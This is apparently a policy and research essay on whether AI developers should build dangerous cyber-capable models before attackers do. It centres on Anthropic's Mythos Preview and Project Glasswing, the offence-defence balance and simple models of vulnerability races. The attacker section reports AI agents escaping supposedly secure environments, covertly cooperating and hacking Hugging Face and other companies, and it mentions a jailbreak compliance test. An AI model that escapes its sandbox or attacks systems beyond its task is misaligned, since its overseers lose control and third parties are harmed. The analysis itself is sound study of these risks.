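# Must Defenders Build the Dangerous AI They Want to Keep from Attackers?

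## Background: keeping AI from attackers, or staying stronger than they are

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence often justify the work as protection. They argue that attackers will soon have powerful AI systems and that only a defender with a stronger system can stop them. Critics answer that building the stronger system may create the danger it was meant to prevent, spread that danger, and push rivals to develop their own systems faster.

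Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text, solve mathematical problems, program computers and operate other software. Few organisations can train one. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of them. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so even fewer organisations produce frontier models.

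Much of the evidence on the argument comes from one case. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about fifty organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), justifies this on the grounds that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that defenders had to act first.

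### Why the dangerous abilities come along with the useful ones

Anthropic did not set out to train a hacking tool. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's skill at attack came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Breaking into a program means reading a lot of someone else's code, guessing where its author went wrong, running the program to check the guess, and continuing after most guesses fail. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, says the model "taught itself" to hack, but this is an overstatement because Anthropic trained it to be good at programming, and hacking is largely programming.

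By-products of this sort can appear suddenly. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Yet Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that nothing unexpected had happened. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by the large AI companies, pointed to a forecast from early 2025. It predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would be 87% a year later, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

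Steady progress in a model's general skill can look like a sudden leap in its ability to carry out attacks, because an attack takes many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a thirty-step attack in about 4% of attempts. At 97% per step, it will succeed in about 40% of attempts. Real models can retry a failed step, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

### One skill, two uses

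A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both attack and defence, and finding software flaws is the standard example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers never intended. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the mistake, for example to crash the machine or run the attacker's commands on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that an attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit. A defender must also find the vulnerability, then write a patch, which is corrected code that closes it. Everyone who runs the software must then install the patch.

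Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, guess where the flaws were and test its guesses. A successful search produced a bug report with steps for reproducing the fault and a small working exploit as proof. The same report can help a maintainer repair the program or an intruder attack it. One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely.

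The abilities useful to attackers and defenders do not overlap perfectly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to build them into complete attacks. Defenders have less use for the second ability. A working exploit helps them decide which flaw to fix first, but a patch works whether or not anyone has written an exploit.

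Much depends on whether attackers or defenders get to a flaw first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, distinguishes zero-day exploitation, in which attackers use a flaw before its public disclosure, from n-day exploitation, in which they respond to the disclosure. Anthropic uses "zero-day" more loosely, for any flaw unknown to the software's developer, so its announcement of thousands of "zero-days" does not mean that anyone had used them in an attack. N-day attacks are possible because a published fix reveals where the flaw was while many machines still have it. Hardening is the general term for making targets harder to attack. One way to do this is to find and fix flaws, which protects users only once the fixes are installed.

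The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts guided, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do not conclude that either side has the advantage. They think the balance depends partly on who gets access to models, where research money goes and what standards govern deployment. They also point out that a power company or hospital cannot easily adopt an AI tool when there is no agreed way to check its reliability, whereas an attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails. Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders, since a model that refuses every question about security will not help an engineer who is trying to protect a server.

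Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but that judgement was soon out of date. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps and, by its estimate, 20 hours of human work to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded systems, but many real systems are not well guarded.

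Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of securing open-source code. One precedent is weak support for a forecast, particularly one from the company that owns the model, and Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. Goldstein repeats the security industry's usual reason for pessimism, which is that a defender has to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once.

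Software may also be a favourable case. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* calls the Glasswing approach "uniquely effective" for cyber risks, because a model that finds flaws can help patch them almost as readily, and warns that other dangers may need a different response. Biology is the obvious example, because the human body can't be patched like software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The defences they list include screening orders for synthetic DNA, reducing the spread of pathogens indoors, and developing vaccines and broad antiviral drugs. AI can speed up some of this work, but defenders can do most of it without a model that can design a pathogen.

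### Denial and outmatching

Denial means protecting people by keeping attackers from obtaining a dangerous capability. Outmatching means protecting people by keeping defenders more capable than attackers, no matter what attackers obtain.

Ways to deny attackers AI include secrecy, physical and digital security around a model, and safeguards against harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. A later Anthropic model, Fable 5, has classifiers that detect requests for cyber work and pass them to an older, weaker model, so it performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks. Fable 5 still has the stronger cyber ability, and Anthropic describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

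Denial fails once a single attacker has the capability and is willing to use it. The clearest way for an attacker to get it is through the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove its safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model as "almost none". The developer also can't take the model back after releasing it. If one developer releases a model with the dangerous capability, denial fails even if every other developer has been careful.

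Outmatching attackers can still work after a model leaks. If attackers get last year's model, defenders who have this year's may already have fixed most of the flaws the older model can find. But the lead shrinks as attackers catch up and programmers write new code with new mistakes, so defenders have to build a stronger model again. This policy has no natural stopping point, and each new model would be more dangerous than the last if it leaked.

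Project Glasswing combined the two approaches. Anthropic withheld the model from the public to give defenders a head start, which is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of a comparable one. Restricting release "only buys time", as Just Security puts it, and the value of that time depends on how much defenders harden their systems during it.

To stay stronger than an attacker who has some capability X, a defender may have to create X first. Once X exists, spies can steal it and customers with legitimate access can misuse it. Competitors can copy it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Meserole warned Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The developer may also lose control of the system. Just Security noted within weeks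 of the launch that an unauthorised group had already gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

The acceleration of attackers is how many months sooner they get a capability because of the defender's own work. Suppose attackers would reach capability X on their own in January 2029. A defender builds X in January 2028, and a copy leaks that July. The defender has had a six-month head start, and attackers have X six months earlier than they otherwise would. The public is safer only if six months of hardening with X prevented more harm than the six additional months of attacks with X caused. If the copy had leaked in the first week, the defender would have gained almost nothing, and attackers would have had X nearly a year early. If attackers had been going to reach X in August 2028 anyway, the July leak would have given it to them only a month early.

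Another option to compare is hardening systems without the dangerous AI. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates regularly, control access and keep proper logs, none of which requires a frontier model.

### Three kinds of attacker

The sum comes out differently depending on who the attacker is.

Criminals and terrorists cannot train a frontier model, so they rely on what others build. Some already profit from this. Meserole describes unsophisticated criminals who use AI to develop and sell ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Keeping dangerous AI from such groups can be effective, because they can get it only if someone else builds it and lets it out. For the same reason, a defender who builds it can do the most damage by losing it to these groups, who could never have built it themselves. Staying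 stronger than these attackers is also hard for their likely targets. A lead held by large technology companies does not by itself protect a small water utility or a local government with outdated systems, and Meserole expects such places to become worth attacking as automation reduces the effort required. Defenders might also have to stop every attack with a biological weapon, since a single success might be enough for the attackers.

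Rival states are in a different position, at least where they can train their own models. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used AI agents in cyber operations. China also has developers close to the frontier, and according to Just Security they have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation. Withholding a model slows such a state without stopping it, which strengthens the case for outmatching. But a lead can also alarm rivals. Anthropic wrote in its launch statement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Just Security predicts that China and Russia will fear that this lead will be used for operations against them, and that Chinese companies will race harder as a result. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect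 itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn.

The attacker can also be an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel does not predict a severe case, but it concludes that stopping the Hugging Face incident gives no assurance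 about more capable agents.

A head start means little when the attacker is the defender's own newest model. That model is the first to have X, so if it misbehaves, attacker and defender get X at the same time. Denial then means not building X, or building only what the developer can contain. Outmatching would require another system, or a combination of people and weaker systems, that can keep the new model in check, and the developer would have to know that it works before turning the new model on.

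## The argument for building first, premise by premise

People who defend building a dangerous system before attackers do rarely set out their whole argument. It has four premises:

1. Someone will build the dangerous capability soon, whatever the careful do.
2. Defending against it takes a system at least as capable.
3. A careful builder can turn a lead into protection.
4. Building does not speed up or arm attackers by more than it protects.

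The conclusion is that the careful should build first.

Premise 4 nearly restates the conclusion, because it says that building prevents more harm than it causes. The first three premises are reasons to believe it. Even if all four are true, the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that building is better than every other use of the same money and talent, such as repairing old software or negotiating a slowdown, as well as better than doing nothing. The second is that someone can tell which developers are careful, which is difficult when every developer claims to be.

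### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 is false if other developers would need a decade to build the capability. It is also false if they depend on the leader, for instance because they train their models on its outputs or learn from its success that a method works. They may then build the capability shortly after the leader does, but whether they build it depends on what the leader does.

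Premise 2 fails if a weaker system is enough for defence, or if even an equal one is too little. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, make a case for the first possibility. They draw on the experience of Estonia, which has defended itself against a far larger adversary since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. They think a small state cannot match attackers' spending, so it should make attacks more expensive, make defence cheaper and ensure that no single incident is decisive. They reject the idea that a defender must be the stronger party, but not the use of AI, since they also want defences that work at machine speed.

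Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives a reason to fear the second possibility. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. As Bengio and colleagues observed, attackers can tolerate tools that often fail.

Premise 3 is demanding. It is true only if the builder gets ahead, keeps its own system under control and delivers protection to other people before the lead runs out.

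Premise 4 is false if the builder's work helps attackers more than it helps everyone else, whether through theft, copying or the pressure it puts on rivals. The amount of help to attackers that would make building a mistake depends on premise 1. Suppose attackers have a 90% chance of getting the capability if the careful developer abstains and a 100% chance if it builds. Building is then better if the resulting defences remove more than a tenth of the harm. If the chances are instead 30% and 90%, the defences must remove more than two-thirds of the harm. This calculation ignores timing, but it shows why advocates put so much weight on premise 1, since the surer they are that others will build, the less their own defences have to achieve.

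### Two versions from theory

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compares AI development to a race in which every runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine that endangers them all. The mines stand for misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Karnofsky is therefore concerned more about careless developers than malicious ones.

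Karnofsky divides developers into the cautious and the incautious. He hopes the cautious will always be collectively strong enough to stop the incautious from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. He expects that if the cautious gave up AI development entirely, the incautious would end up with the more powerful systems. These views roughly match premises 1 and 2.

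Karnofsky recommends six kinds of action, but he does not conclude that cautious developers should build as fast as they can. Only one of the six, "defensive deployment," consists of using powerful AI to stay ahead, and the developer must first be confident enough that the system will not cause a catastrophe. The others are making AI safe, measuring how dangerous it is, negotiating deals to avoid races, keeping sensitive information from incautious developers, and monitoring dangerous projects worldwide. Karnofsky also warns that news of an impressive capability can spur incautious developers to hurry, so premise 4 could fail even if nothing leaks.

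The second theoretical version comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and borrows the strategy-stealing argument from the mathematics of games. In a game like noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way of winning. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, because an extra move never hurts.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to AI. He supposes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources and AI systems that do what they want could use a similar one. Imagine that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1% each. If each group competes as well as the AI, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep about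 99% of the total. Christiano offers this as a first approximation and discusses many ways it could fail.

The assumption supports premise 2, since the human groups can copy the AI's strategy only if their own systems are about as good. But it gives little support to building *first*. In Christiano's example, people are safe because they hold most of the resources, and they would still hold them if they reached each capability at the same time as the AI.

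It also concerns a long contest for influence, which works differently from a single attack. A hospital can search its own software for flaws, as an intruder would. But it gains nothing by breaking into the intruder's computer in return, because the flaw in its own system is still there. Similarly, no one could counter the release of one pathogen by releasing another.

A second difficulty arises when one side cares more than the other about avoiding ruin. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, a comment on an online forum, illustrates this with a game. Player A scores 3 for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Player B scores 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60% chance of making A win and a 40% chance of making both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If both pass, each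 has an even chance of winning.

B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning beats a 50% chance and B doesn't care whether A wins or both lose. A can predict this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2), while pressing is worth 1.8 (60% of 3) and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, despite moving first and having the same button. If A valued B's victory at 1.5 instead of 2, A would press, and both players would face a 40% chance of ruin. The numbers are invented, but a defender who dreads a catastrophe can similarly have reason to surrender to an equally capable attacker who doesn't.

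### The companies' versions

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends building frontier models mainly as a way to study them. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their claims. Anthropic also expects that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

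This is a different version of premise 2, in which a defender needs the dangerous system in order to study it. That doesn't strictly require a lead, because a laboratory six months behind would still have a large model to examine. But Anthropic worries that excessive caution would leave safety researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier".

Anthropic acknowledged the risk in premise 4, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research before offering it to the public. It also planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. In 2026, it made that promise more dependent on its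 rivals' conduct.

In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the researcher Andy Matuschak objects that the essay does not discuss how Anthropic's actions will affect other laboratories. The objection is somewhat unfair, because withholding research and delaying a release are both attempts to limit such effects. But although these measures limit what competitors can copy, they do not reduce the pressure that a successful product puts on competitors once it is on sale.

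OpenAI's version is closer to the argument about attackers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published on 21 October 2026, OpenAI says cyber defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give them a real but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI wants governments and companies to use this window to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive tools become widely available.

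A companion page, OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, describes the window as the gap between defenders who use frontier models and attackers who use open-weight ones. It says defenders have another advantage because they can show an AI agent their own code. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that several companies have since released open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier.

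The window therefore measures a lead over criminals and other users of public models, not over a state with its own private frontier model. The blueprint also doesn't treat maximum speed as necessary for defence. OpenAI lists "pacing the frontier" among its aims, meaning joint action by the leading laboratories and government intervention to keep safety in step with capability.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe accepts the case for building but not for restricting the results to a few users. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe argues that attackers will avoid closed models, where the developer can watch and block them, and use open-weight models with the safety training removed. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack. On this view, a developer who sells a monitored frontier model to almost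 everyone gives attackers little help. Saxe notes that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for years without transforming attackers' methods. This is reasonable evidence about past tools but weaker evidence about agents that can carry out an intrusion from start to finish.

### The states' versions

Between states, the argument concerns the balance of power. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

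Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought the United States and its allies might extend this lead to 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's leading American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces.

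Anthropic also argues that a long lead makes developers safer. When two laboratories are level, it says, each is under pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To support its claim that the leader should be American, the paper cites evidence that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence that American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, but they do not show that American laboratories are careful enough.

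The paper recommends that the United States secure its lead mostly by restricting China's access to technology. The measures include stopping the smuggling of advanced chips, closing off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and punishing distillation. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Such restrictions can widen a country's lead without it building anything sooner. If they set a rival back by a year, the leader could spend some of that year on safety and still be further ahead than before.

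US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left less room for such choices. In September 2026 he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In June he had called that outcome America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

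Taken literally, Bessent's statement makes premise 4 unnecessary, because if nothing else matters once China leads, no amount of leaking or loss of control could make building a mistake. The statement also serves as an argument in domestic politics. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, notes that President Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development.

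By November, Bessent was describing the contest in less absolute terms and wanted the two countries to cooperate on reducing risks while they competed. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a new dialogue would let them share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents. Governments can do that without pausing AI development, but the dialogue suggests that China's conduct is open to some influence.

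Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, has called for cyber "overmatch", a military term for clear superiority over an adversary. The firm sells cyber services to the US government, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues against this whole line of thought. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it falsely promises that a technological lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the result is greater national security. Against the first promise, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He sees little sense in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears so quickly.

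Abiri's figure counts against premise 3, though there can still be a large gap in a particular skill when the gap in average scores is small. For example, a slightly more reliable model can be far better at a thirty-step attack. His second point supports the case for building first. If good rules barely slow development, a careful developer can follow them and keep its lead. His article mainly undermines the step from "we must stay ahead" to "we must therefore drop our safeguards". Someone could accept that criticism and still want to build first under strict rules.

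### When every builder cites the others

Premise 1 is a forecast about what other people will do, and those people can hear the forecast. Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't. In a passage that Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If officials in Beijing take such statements as proof that the Americans will never stop, they have the same reason to carry on. Each side then makes the other's forecast come true by acting on its own.

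The same thing can happen between companies in one country. Karnofsky describes two firms that would both love to move slowly, but each hurries because it expects the other to get there first and be less careful. In September 2026, Axios found that executives and researchers at the real laboratories believed they could not safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as its race with OpenAI.

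The fact that rivals are building doesn't confirm premise 1, because from outside, a rival that builds out of fear looks much like one that would have built anyway. Anthropic's own evidence weakens the premise further. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier only because of their talent, their success in getting around chip controls and their large-scale distillation of American models. If that is right, American models are one reason China will have strong models soon. Anthropic proposes stopping the copying, but until someone does, the claim that "they will have it soon whatever we do" is at best partly true.

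Still, the forecast rests on more than fear of rivals, because AI promises profits and military advantages that would attract developers even if no rival existed. Anthropic points out that China began its largest domestic chip programmes years before the United States restricted exports. One developer also cannot end the race by dropping out. If ten companies each build because the other nine do, and one stops, each remaining company can still cite the other eight as its reason to continue.

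The argument that "someone else will build it" is weaker for a leading developer than for one far behind. A leader that stops takes away the target its rivals are chasing, the outputs they train on, and some of the pressure to hurry, whereas a follower that stops leaves the leader's model in place for others to copy and fear. Yet the leading developers make this argument most often. If each developer builds because it expects the others to, the natural remedy is for several of them to slow down together, with some way of checking that they have.

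### Whether the argument ever ends

Because attackers keep catching up, the four premises apply again to each new model, and OpenAI's releases follow this pattern. In capture-the-flag challenges, a common test of hacking skill, the solver breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27% on these challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November. Two weeks after the blueprint on the defender's window, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) announced a new model and called it "a major leap in security research". If open-weight models always follow a few months behind, defenders keep their lead only as long as developers keep building more capable models.

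Anthropic expects states to keep competing for advantage, and its paper cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. A critic whose complaint appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* thinks the company has also moved its own limits. The critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier.

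An argument can apply repeatedly without being wrong. Doctors update the flu vaccine every year because the virus keeps changing, and nobody counts this against vaccination. Repetition matters when each round risks irreversible harm. If every new model brought a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the total chance would be about 18% after ten models and about 45% after thirty. A developer who looks only at the next model may conclude each time that building is safer than falling behind. That conclusion may be right each time, given the situation at that point, but the whole series may still be worse than an early agreement to stop.

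Supporters of the argument can reply that the rounds will end. Brockman expects AI to change the economics of security in the defender's favour. OpenAI is training models to write far more secure code than humans do, and its models' skill at mathematics could help them prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind, leaving even a stronger attacker none of that kind to exploit. This is a real possibility for software, but it wouldn't cover every route into a computer network. Brockman notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also used leaked login details, which would have worked whatever had been proved about the code. Nothing comparable is in prospect for biology.

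Developers could also decide to stop. *Core views on AI safety* describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to warn the world and help steer it away from building such systems. In a slightly less bleak situation, it might support halting AI progress while safety research continued. But it warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. A developer that relies on this reply needs to say in advance what evidence would make it stop, because when it has to decide, its reasons for building the next model will seem as good as ever.

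### An argument that suits the builders

Those who argue for building first often earn money or influence from building. *The defender's window is closing* ends by inviting readers to apply for OpenAI's cyber models and to use its security software. Abiri thinks the belief that regulation should be sacrificed persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. Matuschak complains that *Core views on AI safety* doesn't address the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who he expects will all face strong pressure to accelerate.

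Lobbying gives the suspicion some support. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing technology companies of issuing public warnings while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Such audits would help establish whether a developer is careful, which premise 3 assumes.

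Some builders have admitted the problem. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its work on AI development might bias it toward expecting rapid progress. Karnofsky warned that developers could easily decide that their own systems were safer than everyone else's and that they should therefore go ahead. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

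None of this refutes the argument. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want your money and still be right, and you can find out by having someone try the lock. Some people inside the companies also say things that don't suit their employers. Axios also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe, though he still believed Anthropic was trying its best.

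A developer that wants to build has a motive to overstate how soon others will succeed and to understate what its own work gives away, so its mistakes are likely to be in those claims. Outsiders can check some of this by measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up, counting the fixes that users have installed and finding out whether a model has leaked. It is much harder to check what rivals would have done if the leader had held back, and premise 1 depends on that claim.

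## How much capability a defender needs

Premise 2 is that a defender needs a system at least as capable as the attacker's. Software is the easiest place to test this premise, because attackers and defenders often search the same code for the same flaws.

### A race to the same flaw

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A program contains a flaw that nobody knows about. Defenders find it at a rate of d per month and attackers at a rate of a per month. A rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance of finding the flaw in a given month and an average wait of five months. Defenders get the AI they need L months before attackers do. After finding the flaw, defenders need m months to write a fix and get it onto users' machines. Attackers win if they find the flaw before the fix is in place.

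As long as m is less than L, attackers win with probability

e^(−d(L − m)) × a / (a + d)

The first part is the chance that defenders still haven't found the flaw after searching for L − m months. If they had found it by then, the fix would be in place when attackers started. The second part is the attackers' chance of winning from that point on, which depends only on the two sides' speeds.

| Head start (L, months) | Time to fix (m, months) | Defenders' rate (d) | Attackers' rate (a) | Attackers get there first |
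|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 49% |

Only the difference between the lead, L, and the time to fix, m, matters, so faster fixing can substitute for a longer lead. Cutting the time to fix from three months to one protects users as much as extending the lead from six months to eight. Faster fixing is also easier to achieve, because a software company can hire people and test patches faster, while an AI developer can lengthen its lead only by building sooner or by slowing others down.

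The last row shows a defender that searches half as fast as the attacker. It does badly with three months between L and m, but if it had nearly nine, attackers would again find the flaw first only 27% of the time. If the defender's system cannot find the flaw at all, d is zero, and the formula gives attackers a 100% chance of finding it first, whatever the head start. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether weaker models find difficult flaws slowly or never.

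### Why the lead has to be renewed

Some models seem unable to find certain flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models only the machine code of twelve core Windows components, with no hint of where to look. To get credit, a model had to crash Windows through a flaw and explain the cause. Together, the models found 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

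The researchers also checked which parts of the code each model had read. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found one of these new flaws, another model had examined the same function (a small named unit of a program) within the same budget and never reported a flaw there.

Giving a weaker model more time did not help much either. In the last third of their budgets, Grok 4.7 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept submitting reports but found only one and two new flaws respectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last third, nearly twice as many as in its middle third, which shows that plenty of flaws remained. The weaker models had almost run out of flaws they could recognise.

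A defender that has fixed every flaw its current model can find is fairly safe from attackers with a similar model, but may not be safe from those with next year's. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes code with this problem as having weak "forward security", and warns that when an AI searcher doesn't find a flaw, it often just hasn't reached the flaw yet. Each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones couldn't, so attackers and defenders race again to find them first. If attackers are going to get that model, defenders need access to it before they do.

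### Whether the flaws run out

These races would matter less and less if software had a limited stock of flaws and defenders kept removing them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, work out what happens in that case when both sides invest more. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. On average, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

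A × (N − D) / N

which is the attacker's finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender missed. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 of a flaw to itself. If each finds five, it has 2.5. At eight each the number is back down to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero.

Growing investment therefore helps attackers first and defenders later. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. As investment continues to grow, defenders eventually find almost every flaw.

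In this example the defender eventually wins without ever being stronger than the attacker. That is a serious objection to building first as a permanent policy, since matching the attacker would eventually be enough. Before then, however, the public becomes less safe when both sides go from one find to five, even though the defender has kept up.

The result also assumes that defenders keep up, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many organisations may not make the investment. If a defender still finds two flaws while the attacker goes from finding two to finding ten, the number of flaws known only to the attacker rises from 1.6 to 8.

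More investment doesn't always favour defence in the end, and Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as an example. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of ten get through, and so do twenty out of a hundred. The ship could not fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Software is different because a correct patch completely stops attacks through that flaw, and defenders can hope to patch every flaw.

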